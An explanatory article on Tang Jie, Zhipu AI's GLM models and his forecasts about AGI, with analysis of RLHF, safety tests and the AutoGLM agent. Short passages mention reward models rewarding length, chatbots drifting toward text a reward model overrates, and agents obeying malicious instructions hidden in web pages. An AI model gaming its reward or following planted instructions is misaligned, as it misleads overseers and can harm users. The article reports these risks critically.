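# Tang Jie of Tsinghua and Zhipu AI on the road to AGI and the safety of large models

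## Tang Jie, Zhipu and the GLM models

Tang Jie (唐杰) is a Chinese computer scientist, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the founder and chief scientist of Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai. Zhipu makes the GLM (General Language Model) family of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Tang often speaks and writes about how such models might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and how people should keep them safe. He defines AGI as the sum of human intelligence with the power to create original knowledge.

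### Career

Tang belongs to the Knowledge Engineering Group, a laboratory in Tsinghua's computer science department. In a January 2026 keynote, which ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates in abridged form, he said he had graduated in 2006 and been at Tsinghua for about twenty years. He said he had worked on only two things there: AMiner, a search and data-mining system for academic literature, and large models. Until 2019 his laboratory worked on graph neural networks, which learn from data about connections, and on knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things. By his account, it was doing well internationally in both. That year it stopped both and moved everyone to large models. The group also spun Zhipu out of the university's research in 2019, with Tsinghua's support.

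Zhang Peng is Zhipu's chief executive, so a post by Tang about AGI is not by itself company policy. Tang has also held a post at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute that built some of China's first very large models. A profile on the Chinese portal NetEase (网易), *智谱创始人唐杰透露:原生多模态模型将在数月内上线*, calls him a former vice president (副院长) of the institute but gives no dates. It adds that he supervised Yang Zhilin when Yang was an undergraduate. Yang later founded Moonshot AI, which makes the rival Kimi models. Tang talks about large models as someone who has built them since before ChatGPT existed and who has a company to promote.

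### How developers make a language model

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. It takes in text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and it writes whole sentences by repeating this step. In pre-training, developers run enormous amounts of text through the network and adjust the parameters to improve its predictions. The resulting base model has learned a lot but is still awkward to use. In his 2023 slides, *From GLM-130B to ChatGLM*, Tang used the example of a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. Neither OpenAI's GPT-3 nor his own group's GLM-130B gave a satisfying answer unless the user carefully designed the prompt.

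Post-training covers everything developers do to the base model afterwards. They show it examples of good answers, which is supervised fine-tuning, and then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pushes it towards answers that people prefer. In his slides, Tang compares the three stages to reading books, getting an education and fitting into society. More recent post-training relies on rewards for results that a computer can check. Tang said in the keynote that after GLM-4.5 was released in July 2025, users complained that it could not program a working game of Plants vs. Zombies. His team collected many programming environments in which a machine can verify the result, and trained the model on those.

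Model size matters too. Tang's (唐) 2024 slides, *GLM*, give the example of a question about the price of five jin of watermelon at ten yuan a jin (half a kilogram). The model with 10 billion parameters answered 30 yuan, while the one with 130 billion correctly answered 50.

Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model and run it themselves. Users access a closed model through an API on the developer's servers, and the developer can change the model or cut off access at any time. Nobody can recall weights once people have copied them, which is why Tang's later argument that openness makes AI safer is contentious.

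### From WuDao to GLM-130B

BAAI presented WuDao 2.0 in 2021 with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times the 175 billion of GPT-3. Tang, who led the project, still put the two figures on one timeline in his 2023 slides, although they do not measure the same thing. GPT-3 is a dense model, which uses every parameter to process every token. WuDao 2.0 was a mixture of experts, in which some layers held many parallel sub-networks, called "experts", and a small routing network sent each token to only a few of them. If a layer has 64 experts of equal size and each token is sent to two, only about 3% of the expert parameters in that layer are used for that token. The total parameter count therefore indicates how much the model can store, but is a poor guide to how much computation goes into an answer.

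GLM-130B is a dense model, so it was not a step backwards, although it has less than a tenth as many parameters as WuDao. Its design differs somewhat from that of GPT models, which learn by predicting the next token. The GLM method removes stretches of text and trains the network to restore them token by token, which combines filling gaps with generating text. Tang, one of the method's inventors, rates it in his slides as the only one of four designs that is good at understanding text, generating it from a given input and generating it freely.

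Training took the group into trouble that few academic laboratories had met. The 2023 slides describe eight months of frequent hardware failures and unstable runs. One cause lay in the layer that turns words into numbers, whose gradients (the signals that tell parameters how to change) could grow far larger than those elsewhere in the network. The team's remedy fits in a line:

embedding = α × embedding + (1 − α) × embedding, held constant

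The layer's value stays the same, but only the first term passes on a gradient, so a small α shrinks the gradient by that factor.

In a letter of July 2026, Tang placed GLM-130B a year and a half before ChatGPT's breakthrough, but his own slides date the model to August 2022 and ChatGPT to November 2022, a lead of three months. Even counting from December 2021, when the group conceived the project, the lead is only eleven months. The group was working on very large models well before the chatbot boom. Its first paper on the GLM method, from March 2021, and WuDao 2.0, from a few months later, came roughly a year and a half before ChatGPT. Tang may have confused the history of the whole line with that of its best-known early member.

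### The later models and their weights

The early releases were open to different degrees. Tang's 2023 slides describe GLM-130B as open source and report research-use requests for it from about 1,000 organisations in 70 countries between August 2022 and March 2023. The chat version followed in March 2023. The group released ChatGLM-6B, with 6.2 billion parameters, for anyone to download, and a compressed version needed only 6 gigabytes of memory. It kept the commercially valuable 130-billion-parameter chat model behind an API.

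Zhipu later opened its flagships as well. GLM-4 came out in January 2024. GLM-4.5, which combined reasoning, programming and agent abilities (acting through software tools) in one model, came out on 28 July 2025, and Tang said the company had opened it for everyone to use. GLM-5 followed in early 2026, and GLM-5.2 that June. AI寒武纪 reports in *GLM-5.2 正式发布* (2026) that GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters and open weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice. The model accepts a million tokens of text at once. On FrontierSWE, a test of long programming jobs, it scored 74.4, about 1% behind Claude Opus 4.8, then a leading closed model from the American company Anthropic.

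GLM-5.3 (14 August 2026) shows what post-training alone can do. Lü (吕, 2026) reports in *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* that Zhipu kept the same base model and parameter count and put all its effort into longer post-training, more varied task environments and more reinforcement learning. By the company's figures, the score rose from 4.6 to 28.3 on Terminal-Bench 3.0, which sets tasks in a real command-line environment, and from 46.2 to 66.9 on DeepSWE, another test of long software tasks.

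The latest model as of early December 2026 is GLM-5.4, which Zhipu announced on 23 November. It is the company's first flagship to use a "Loop Transformer". Luo (罗, 2026) explains in *智谱发布GLM-5.4，瞄准泛AI编程领域* that the model runs the same group of layers several times, so it does more computation per answer without having more parameters. The parameter count alone therefore understates how much computation a looped model does on each token, although it overstates the amount for a mixture of experts. Zhipu claims that GLM-5.4 has the intelligence of a model with two to three trillion parameters. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) reports that the company had published neither the parameter count nor benchmark results at launch, so outsiders could not easily check this claim at the time.

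Zhipu released GLM-5.4 in stages. Subscribers to its coding service got the model immediately, while the API was to wait for a safety assessment. The API opened on 2 December at the previous model's price, according to IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026). A day later the model was available through China's national supercomputing network, according to Zhao (赵, 2026) in *智谱GLM-5.4上线国家超算互联网*. Zhipu had said it intended to release the weights "responsibly" but had given no date.

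### The US Entity List

In January 2025, between GLM-4 and GLM-4.5, the US government placed Zhipu on the Entity List, which subjects the supply of American technology to listed organisations to special licensing rules. The Federal Register (2025) notice of 16 January includes the main company, Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology, and others such as Beijing Lingxin Intelligent Technology. A committee of the Departments of Commerce, Defense, State, Energy and, in some cases, the Treasury makes these decisions. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that publishes the list, the committee adds names by majority vote and removes them by unanimous vote.

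The notice's official summary, reproduced by FR Tracker, gives the same reason for all 11 Chinese entities in the rule, that the government had determined they were acting contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or both. The Commerce Department listed 27 firms at that time, 25 of them in China, and made the sharper political accusation that they were supporting Beijing's military advance, according to Report's *Chinese AI firm Zhipu strongly opposes inclusion in US export control entity list* (2025), citing the South China Morning Post.

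The listing imposes a licence requirement, which Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security adopted rule on addition of entities* describes as covering all exports and re-exports to the named companies. It restricts what Zhipu can buy, especially chips, but does not stop anyone abroad from downloading a GLM model.

Zhipu answered that the decision had no factual basis. It also said that the listing would not significantly affect its business because it had all the core technology it needed, as Yicai reported in *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact* (2025). Zhipu's work with Chinese chips partly supports this claim. While preparing GLM-130B, the group worked with processors from Hygon, Huawei and Sunway as well as Nvidia, and it trained CodeGeeX, a programming model, on more than 1,000 Huawei chips. Zhipu was also using Chinese chips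 in September 2026. But technical know-how does not guarantee a large supply of fast chips, and the company's steady releases after January 2025 don't show what it would have built with a larger supply.

### Compute and the gap with American laboratories

Tang acknowledged in both his 2023 and 2024 slides that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had revealed his side's research to be a generation behind. But in the 2024 slides he also claimed that a version of GLM-4 matched GPT-4 Turbo in general ability.

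Tang made his best-known remark on the subject at AGI-Next, a summit that Tsinghua and Zhipu held in Beijing on 10 January 2026. Chinese laboratories had just had a good year with open models, and some people thought they had overtaken the Americans. Tang disagreed, saying "our gap might still be widening". His reason was that most American models remain closed. He suggested that Chinese developers were happily comparing their open models with one another, while the gap had not narrowed as they imagined. He gave no measurement of the gap, and outsiders would find it hard to measure a lead held in closed models.

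The summit's most quoted figure on computing power came from Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models. He estimated that total American computing power might exceed China's by one to two orders of magnitude, and said that serving customers used up most of what Chinese teams had. Tang spoke about scaling in more general terms. He expected to keep adding data and looking for the ceiling, which he called scaling the known, but he also wanted room for "scaling the unknown", the search for methods nobody has found yet. In a post on X that spring, he wrote that letting a model train itself might waste some computing power but would save human labour and time, which are scarcer. He pointed to a rumoured cluster of two million chips for Anthropic's Claude as a sign of where the leaders were heading.

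Published test results since January offer some evidence of a narrower gap. In *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model*, Shen (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 was the first Chinese model to reach the global top three on a major benchmark. GLM-5.3 then scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of reasoning about software vulnerabilities, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. However, on Zhipu's own programming benchmark at the highest effort setting, it scored 34.5%, compared with 39.5% for Claude Fable 5. All the GLM-5.3 comparisons come from Zhipu.

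Tang seems to have become more confident. According to 快科技's *国产最大最强大模型GLM-5.5有望月底发布* (2026), Elon Musk had expected Chinese companies to match Fable in 2027, and Tang replied that it would happen in 2026. The source is poor. Its main story, drawn from notes circulating online, was that a GLM-5.5 with up to 3.5 trillion parameters would appear around the end of October, but three weeks later Zhipu released GLM-5.4 instead. Even if Tang did say it, "Fable's level" is vague, since a model could reach it on one test but not on another.

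### The Hong Kong listing

Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 at HK$116.20 each. By late May they traded at about HK$1,090, according to the NetEase profile, and the company's market value had passed HK$500 billion. Since the listing, investors have also followed Tang's remarks. When he wrote on X that a natively multimodal model, one trained from the start on images and sound as well as text, would arrive within months, the profile treated the date as support for the company's next pitch to investors. In the summer a user asked under one of his posts whether GLM still had a chance after "epic" upgrades from Qwen and Kimi. Tang replied "epic plus", and the financial press greeted GLM-5.3 as the model he had promised.

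GLM-5.4 added vision in November, but not the joint handling of sight, sound and touch that Tang had described at AGI-Next. His forecasts about AGI are harder to check against a product. They also favour long programming and agent tasks, which Zhipu sells its models for, so they could help the company's share price even if he sincerely believes them.

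## What Tang has said about the stages and timing of AGI

Since 2023 Tang has described the road to AGI in two slide decks, a conference talk, a keynote, a long post on X and a letter to Zhipu's staff. The first steps are almost the same throughout: a model stores knowledge, learns to reason and then learns to act. The later steps vary considerably, as does his willingness to say what year they will happen.

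### The plan from 2019

In his 2023 slides, Tang presents a five-year plan, begun in 2019, for a "cognitive" model. The plan is based on a psychological theory that divides human thought into System 1, which is fast, automatic and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow, deliberate and logical. His group tried the idea in 2019 on questions that take several steps to answer, such as who directed the 2003 film with scenes shot at the Quality Cafe in Los Angeles. The fast part of the program read passages and collected candidates: the cafe, then two films shot there, then their directors. The slow part compared these with the question and chose Todd Phillips, who directed *Old School*.

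In the larger plan, pre-trained models hold the knowledge, and a second part makes decisions, catches errors and learns from users' feedback and its own reflection. Tang's diagram of the plan includes GLM-130B and ChatGLM, which his group built years later, so he must have redrawn at least part of it. But the film-director experiment does date from 2019, so the two-system idea is as old as he says.

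The same slides contain his most specific timetable, a ten-year plan in four stages. After one year, the group would match ChatGPT. After three, it would have new results in multimodal training, and its models would use tools. After five, machines would reflect, make decisions and work with people. The goal for the tenth year, 2033 if counted from 2023, is AGI, which here means machines that express emotion, discover scientific laws, innovate on their own and have "initial consciousness". Tang wrote this as a research programme, with a line about national needs underneath, so it is closer to a target than a forecast.

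In *The ChatGLM's Road to AGI*, a 2024 talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Tang presented the path to AGI as a series of products. A text chatbot comes first, then a chatbot that also handles images. Next is a virtual assistant that operates a phone or computer through its screen, which his group later built as AutoGLM. A robot assistant in the real world follows, and the last step is labelled "AGI?". Along the way, the model moves from responding to requests to acting on its own initiative. Tang also planned a "GLM-zero" that would generate its own instructions, reflect on its answers and criticise them. The name recalls AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself.

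The talk also gave a reason to expect new abilities to appear in stages. Tang and his colleagues had plotted test scores against pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On four tests of knowledge and arithmetic, models of three sizes all guessed at random until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. With L for the loss and η for the threshold:

performance = f(L) if L < η, otherwise 0

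Loss falls predictably as the number of parameters N grows, roughly as L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove. The ability therefore appears once the loss falls to η, which happens when N reaches N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α). Other researchers had argued that such jumps are an illusion created by all-or-nothing scoring, but Tang's group still found the threshold when it used continuous scores. Researchers can measure η only after some model has crossed it, so they cannot use the formula to predict the size at which AGI would appear.

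In his 2024 slides, Tang asked whether 2024 was the first year of AGI. He also explained that "soon" in two of his earlier predictions meant 5 to 20 years. In 2019 he had predicted that AI would soon surpass people on cognitive problems that a computational model can describe, and in 2023 that it would soon teach itself to surpass people in every respect, which he called superintelligence. The range for the 2023 prediction is 2028 to 2043, which starts five years before his own target date for AGI. These figures are little more than a general expectation.

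### The keynote of January 2026

At AGI-Next, Tang described models as progressing from simple questions to arithmetic, then to graduate-level reasoning, and then to Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert questions from many disciplines. Phan and colleagues, who introduced the exam in early 2025, reported a best score of 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. Models have therefore completed most of the last stage Tang described, but every question on the exam has an answer that somebody already knows, and his test for AGI is creating new knowledge.

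The training method he recommended, reinforcement learning with rewards that a computer can check, has a similar limit. Tests can show whether a program runs, but it is much harder to think of an automatic check that could have shown in 1915 that a model was close to general relativity.

Tang wanted models that act, partly because he thought there was little left to explore in chat. According to 36Kr's introduction to his July letter, he said at an event that DeepSeek R1, the Chinese reasoning model of January 2025, had largely ended the exploration of the chat paradigm, and that Zhipu then bet on coding and reasoning. *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (Du, 2026) reports that the speakers at AGI-Next agreed that chat interfaces were nearing their limits. Tang was also defending an earlier decision, since Zhipu had begun moving its resources to coding in early 2025.

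He then listed what people have and models still lack, according to ChinaTalk's translation. Models need "sensory integration", the ability to combine sight, sound and touch into one perception. They also need better memory and continual learning, which means learning from experience while in use. A person has short-term, working and long-term memory, and Tang adds humanity's written record as a fourth level. The last item on his list was reflection and self-awareness.

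For 2026, Tang planned new model architectures with very long context, memory and continual learning. He expected sensory integration to make long tasks on phones and computers possible. He said an AI that completes such tasks would have "achieved an occupation", and only then could it move into a body and the physical world. He made a more modest claim about superintelligence, that computers can store more, run more complex logic and search faster than people, and that these abilities together might exceed human ability "in certain areas".

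### Long-horizon tasks and the three peaks

By May, Tang had changed his mind about what stood in the way of AGI. In a post on X, which NetEase reproduced in full, he wrote that the year's most likely breakthrough was in long-horizon tasks. His example was a model that would learn a professional hacker's intuition and methods, then use them to search for software vulnerabilities around the clock. He predicted that groups of such agents would follow, along with the "None Person Company", a business with no human staff.

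This vision requires memory, continual learning and self-judging (a model's ability to assess its own work). Tang admitted that he used to expect these to take "massive paradigm shifts and years of research", but he now thought engineering tricks would achieve them first. In his view, context windows of a million tokens and retrieval, in which a program finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, had gone a long way towards providing memory. Developers were releasing new models monthly, and if they reached weekly updates by 2027, that would in practice amount to continual learning. He described self-judging as the most elusive of the three and as the tipping point, and full self-training as "the endgame".

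In the letter of 11 July 2026, titled "The great wave has come" (巨浪已来), Tang turned the post into company strategy. He defines AGI there as the sum of all human intelligence, rather than that of one genius, and says the only standard for reaching it is original knowledge on the level of relativity. In May he had credited that standard to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. 字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026) explains it as a thought experiment about whether an AI with all the information of Einstein's time could derive general relativity by itself. Hassabis answered that today's systems clearly could not.

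Three peaks stand on the way:

- **Long-horizon tasks**, which a model plans and carries out over weeks, months or even years.
- **Autonomous agent systems**, in which many agents work together day and night and run a fully automated company.
- **Self-evolution**, in which models write code, clean and synthesise data, and train themselves. Tang writes that AI training AI has already taken shape.

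After the peaks, Tang expects AI to begin learning what "I" means, then to reach human emotion and, further off, consciousness. He sees superintelligence as the final stage.

Unlike in the 2024 talk, the main stages include neither the robot nor multimodal perception, which had been a priority only six months earlier. Self-training, previously a named research project, is now the last obstacle before the summit.

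Under a strategy Tang calls "Touch High" (摸高), Zhipu plans to invest for two years in the next level of AGI instead of quick revenue. For long tasks, it wants a new memory architecture and models that can split a goal such as designing a cancer drug into thousands of smaller jobs. It also wants a society of thousands of agents with different skills and "personalities", which debate and check one another's code. For self-training, it plans to rely on synthetic data, models that compete with each other, and systems that rewrite their own code inside a sandbox. Safety is the fourth area of investment.

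Two days before the letter, on 9 July, Zhipu raised about HK$31.4 billion from new shares, 字母榜 reports. The company said it would spend all of it by the end of 2027, on research and computing but also on commercial expansion, acquisitions and working capital. 字母榜 reads the letter as Tang's account of where the money would go. On that reading, the two-year horizon has a financial explanation as well as a technical one.

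In October, at ICAIS 2026, a conference on AI scientists, he said that AI could once learn everything from data but now had to learn from people how to solve complex problems, according to 东方财富网's *智谱唐杰：以前AI从数据中学习，现在AI要向人类学习* (2026). This is slightly at odds with the plan for models to train themselves because good human data is running out. The hacker example suggests he might reconcile the two by having the model first adopt an expert's way of working, then practise it on a scale no expert could manage.

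### DeepMind's hundred million instances

Tang cited a Google DeepMind report, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), to show that he was not alone in expecting superintelligence. In his summary, superintelligence might be "squeezed" out even if individual models never rose above human level, as long as computing power kept growing. If it grew tenfold a year, 100 million copies of AGI would be running after five years. They would share one underlying brain, think a hundred times more efficiently and copy experience freely. Together they would amount to superintelligence.

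The arithmetic implies a starting number, which Genewein and colleagues state outright: 1,000 copies, because the first AGI might be expensive to run.

1,000 × 10⁵ = 100,000,000

But they offer the speed-up as an alternative use of the same computing power, which could run either 100 million copies at the original speed or 1 million copies a hundred times faster. If Tang means thinking speed, he has counted the growth twice, because running 100 million copies at a hundred times the speed would need 100 times more capacity, or two more years of growth at the same rate.

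He also attributes the growth to computing power alone. The tenfold figure refers to "effective compute", the product of three yearly trends: chips that are 1.5 times better for the money, 2.5 times more spending, and algorithms that need a third of the computation for the same result. Genewein and colleagues round the product down from 11.25. Without better algorithms, growth is 3.75-fold a year, and 1,000 copies become about 740,000 after five years. That is still a large workforce, but less than a hundredth of the number in the letter.

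Tang states the conclusion more firmly than his source does, though it has a basis there. After giving the numbers, Genewein and colleagues ask whether such scaling would produce superintelligence and leave the question open. Later they write that it is hard to deny that it would with millions or billions of copies, each running orders of magnitude faster. They set a high bar for superintelligence, which is to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. They also question how much identical models would gain from working together, since human groups benefit from the differences between their members.

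A larger problem is that Genewein and colleagues define AGI differently from Tang. They mean a system about as capable as the median person at most cognitive tasks. Tang means one that holds the intelligence of all humanity and produces new physics, which is close to what they call superintelligence. The route his letter borrows from them therefore starts with a much less capable system than the AGI he describes. The five years also begin when the first AGI runs, so the projection gives no date for either stage.

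### The dates he has given

| Stated in | Stage | Time given |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Cognitive model with fast and slow thinking | 5 years (2024) |
| 2019 | AI passes people on cognitive problems that can be computed | 5–20 years (2024–2039) |
| 2023 | Match ChatGPT; new multimodal research; human–AI collaboration | 1, 3 and 5 years (2024, 2026, 2028) |
| 2023 | AGI with initial consciousness | 10 years (2033) |
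| 2023 | Superintelligence | 5–20 years (2028–2043) |
| January 2026 | Possible take-off of AI for science | 2026 |
| May 2026 | Natively multimodal GLM model | Within months |
| May 2026 | Breakthrough in long-horizon tasks | 2026 |
| May 2026 | Weekly model updates, if the pace continues | 2027 |
| July 2026 | Touch High plan | 2 years (mid-2028) |

Tang gives no date for AGI in the May post or the July letter, and none appears in ChinaTalk's abridged translation of the keynote. He does not withdraw his earlier target of 2033 in any of them either. His definition of AGI has become more demanding since he set that target, so the target may no longer refer to the same thing.

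### Memory and continual learning

Much of Tang's new confidence depends on the claim that long context and frequent releases can substitute for memory and continual learning. There are practical reasons to doubt this. An agent that reads and writes 50 tokens a second fills a million-token window in under six hours and processes about 30 million tokens in a week, so on a task lasting several months it must constantly decide what to keep. Retrieval helps only if the agent stored the right information and can find it again. A new release reflects the data the developer chose to train on, which may not include what one agent recently learned about one customer's software.

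Faster, Please!'s *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence* quotes the opposing view that AGI still needs one or two big breakthroughs, probably in areas such as continual learning and memory that keeps only what matters. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that today's methods are not enough for AGI, and list continual learning as one of the things missing.

Tang's best reply is that the whole system matters more than the network's weights. People also forget most of what they read, and they manage long projects with notes, files and colleagues. Genewein and colleagues describe a similar process in which models produce tools, proofs and notes that later models use or train on. They say some people call this continual learning in the widest sense. They also treat longer context and continual learning as extensions of current methods that don't need a new paradigm.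 This supports the direction of Tang's argument, but not the pace he expects.

His own company's record offers less support. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, GLM-5.3 62 days later and GLM-5.4 101 days after that, so its flagship releases were getting further from a weekly schedule. The Touch High plan also calls for a new memory architecture, which would hardly be necessary if existing tricks were enough. Tang's wording is careful. He wrote in May that true continual learning "remains difficult", and in July that long context and retrieval approach an early form of memory. Agents may well do useful work for weeks with long context and retrieval, but that is a weak reason to think that continual learning is no longer a research problem.

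### Self-awareness and consciousness

In the letter, Tang puts self-awareness after the three peaks, as if enough capability would bring it about. He had been more tentative in January, when he called it a very difficult problem on which experts disagree and described himself as "somewhat supportive" of the possibility. He used the term fairly concretely then, to mean that a machine can explain what it produced, why, and with what goal. He said AI might have consciousness "one day".

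These are separate claims. A model can learn to track its own errors and limits, and researchers can test whether it does. It can also produce a fluent explanation of its behaviour that has little to do with the computation that produced the behaviour, because its training text is full of people explaining themselves. Whether the model has subjective experience is a further question, and a score on a long programming task doesn't answer it. Self-evolution doesn't help answer it either. Genewein and colleagues stress that the "self" in recursive self-improvement is purely structural, meaning only that the process acts on itself.

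The case for a connection is strongest for the first kind of self-awareness. An agent that works alone for months has to keep track of what it has done, what it is allowed to do and when it is likely to be wrong, so training for long tasks should favour agents that have some model of themselves. Lin Junyang said at AGI-Next that a self-aware model would first need a long enough context.

Tang's argument about consciousness dates from a 2020 note, which he included in the 2023 slides. He started from global workspace theory, which holds that a thought is conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. He compared unconscious processors to pre-trained models, conscious learning to training with a goal, and the links between them to attention, the mechanism a language model uses to weigh different parts of its input. If consciousness consists in organising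 information this way, engineers could in principle build it. Many philosophers reject that premise, and even those who accept it would look for the right architecture, which a more capable model would not necessarily have.

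## What the research shows about alignment, agents and self-improvement

Tang sees self-judging as the tipping point on the road to AGI. His group's papers and Zhipu's engineering reports show machines gradually taking over some of the judging. In 2024, people compared pairs of the chatbot's answers. By September 2026, an agent was checking its own changes to a computer system, using tests that engineers had built for it.

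### Learning from human preferences

*ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024), which Tang co-authored, describes how Zhipu and Tsinghua applied RLHF to the models behind their ChatGLM service. The team started from a model already trained with supervised fine-tuning. It collected prompts based on real uses and filtered out unclear or unanswerable ones, such as a request for tomorrow's lottery numbers. Annotators then chose the better of two answers to each prompt.

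The team used 221,866 of these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a score r. For a prompt x, the training minimises

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns the gap between the scores into a probability. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the rejected one 1, σ(1) is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are the wrong way round, σ(−1) is 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. Training therefore pushes the two scores apart in the direction the annotators chose.

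This loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same loss as 2 and 1. The scores fluctuated a lot during training, so the team added a penalty equal to the sum of their squares to keep them near zero. The penalty is 5 for the lower pair and 20,605 for the higher one. People also tend to prefer longer answers, so a reward model can learn to reward length instead of content. To prevent this, the team grouped the pairs by difference in length and, within each group, balanced the cases in which the longer answer had won and lost.

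In the next step, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the chatbot towards higher scores. The quantity it maximises is

r(x, answer) − r(x, reference answer) − β × (distance from the fine-tuned model)

The reference is an answer to the same prompt, which the team generated beforehand. Subtracting its score adjusts for differences in typical scores between tasks. A score of 3 is worth +2 if the reference scored 1, but −1 if the reference scored 4. The last term, weighted by β, helps keep the chatbot from drifting into odd text that the reward model scores too highly. The training still had side effects. The model stopped calling itself ChatGLM and sometimes produced invalid JSON, a common data format, so the team mixed some human-written examples back in.

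Human evaluators compared the 32-billion-parameter model before and after PPO on 400 Chinese instructions. They preferred the new version in 30% of cases and the old one in 15%, and called the other 55% ties. The new version's lead was large in creative writing (40% to 8%) and negligible in mathematics (16% to 14%). On AlignBench, a set of 683 questions marked by GPT-4, the score rose from 6.37 to 6.75 out of 10. Part of that rise may come from length, since the average answer grew from 306 to 380 tokens and GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers.

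The reward model matched human judgments on only 65% of the test pairs, where guessing would match 50%. A reward model this weak can still improve a chatbot because random errors partly cancel out over many comparisons, but the chatbot learns the consistent errors. Hou and colleagues also found it hard to get the reward model to identify mistakes in code, which matters more now that Zhipu mainly sells programming models.

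The paper contains little about safety. Annotators considered both helpfulness, which included accuracy and fluency, and safety, meaning the absence of harmful, toxic or potentially controversial content. But they gave one overall verdict, and the team did not report how often safety decided it. Safety was not one of the eight areas in the human evaluation or one of AlignBench's eight categories. The measured gain is therefore almost entirely in helpfulness, although the team also describes the resulting answers as safer.

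### Safety tests in the later reports

Zhipu tested safety separately in its technical report *GLM-4.5* (2025), using SafetyBench, which has 11,435 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English across seven categories. GLM-4.5 scored 89.87, close to Kimi-K2 (90.48) and GPT-4.1 (89.71). It did best on physical health, at 96.67, and scored 90.97 on illegal activities. Zhipu acknowledged that the model had room for improvement on unfairness and bias. If the overall score is a plain average of the seven categories, the model's scores for unfairness and bias and for offensiveness averaged only about 80.

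A multiple-choice test measures whether a model can pick the safe option from a list, but not whether it refuses a disguised dangerous request or how it acts when given tools and a goal. The lack of testing with tools is a serious gap for GLM-4.5, which was built for agent work.

*GLM-5* (2026) outlines a three-part evaluation of Zhipu's model: public tests of agent work, reasoning and coding; an internal programming suite called CC-Bench-V2; and tests of general abilities in five everyday uses. The outline lists no separate safety test. Later post-training, for GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.3, also concentrated on programming.

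### AutoGLM

*AutoGLM* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024), which Tang also co-authored, describes the screen-operating assistant from his 2024 talk, built for web browsers and Android phones. The team's first idea was to separate planning from "grounding", or finding the right place on the screen. The planner gives an instruction to click "the 'Submit' button on the bottom right", and a second model turns that description into coordinates such as [823, 684].

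The team separated planning from grounding because existing models were better at deciding what to do than at locating where on the screen to do it. The team could also generate grounding examples automatically in large numbers, which is much harder to do with good plans. In a test on web tasks, it added its grounding model to OpenAI's models, which still did the planning. The success rate of GPT-4o working from screenshots rose from 18.2% to 27.3%, and that of an older GPT-4 vision model rose from 18.8% to 36.4%.

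The second idea was to let the planner learn from practice. About 1,000 demonstrations brought a 9-billion-parameter GLM-4 model to a 22.4% success rate on the web tasks, and then the team ran out of both demonstrations and tasks. Imitation has another weakness, which is that a flawless demonstration never teaches an agent how to recover from a mistake. The team therefore set up a loop:

1. The agent attempts a set of tasks.
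2. A program rewrites the instructions of the failed tasks into simpler or harder versions.
3. A critic, a model trained to estimate the agent's chances, filters the new tasks.
4. The agent trains on what remains, and the loop starts again.

The model kept its old skills as the tasks changed because training limited how much each update could alter it and replayed selected earlier attempts.

| Test | AutoGLM | Other systems |
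|---|---|---|
| VAB-WebArena-Lite (165 web tasks) | 55.2%; 59.1% with a second attempt | GPT-4o 18.2% |
| OpenTable (200 restaurant bookings) | 96.2% | GPT-4o 62.6%; Agent Q 81.7% |
| AndroidLab (phone tasks) | 36.2% | GPT-4o 31.2%; Claude 3.5 Sonnet 29.0% |
| Common tasks in seven Chinese apps | 89.7% | not compared |

The web results somewhat overstate AutoGLM's ability, because the team had trained it in the same environments. The OpenTable comparison with Agent Q is also inexact, because the original questions were not public and the team wrote its own. On phones, AutoGLM's success rate ranged from 36% to 90% depending on the tasks, so neither figure is a general measure of how well it uses a phone.

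Liu and colleagues measured whether the agent finished its task, but not whether it would refuse a harmful instruction or ignore a malicious one hidden in a web page. Obeying either is an obvious risk for software that can order goods and post messages. They did argue for gradual release to users, partly so that researchers could study the risks. They also wrote that agents should augment people and not replace them, which is hard to reconcile with Tang's later "None Person Company".

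### Longer tasks

Recovering from errors matters more as tasks get longer. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time but can't repair a mistake completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. The practice loop in AutoGLM is therefore relevant to long-horizon tasks, the first of the three peaks in Tang's July letter.

GLM-5.1, released in April 2026, can work on a single coding task for up to eight hours, planning, running, testing and improving its code in a loop, according to TechBriefly's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.1 model surpassing competitors in benchmarks* (2026). That figure doesn't measure how often the result is good, and it is far shorter than the weeks, months or years in Tang's letter.

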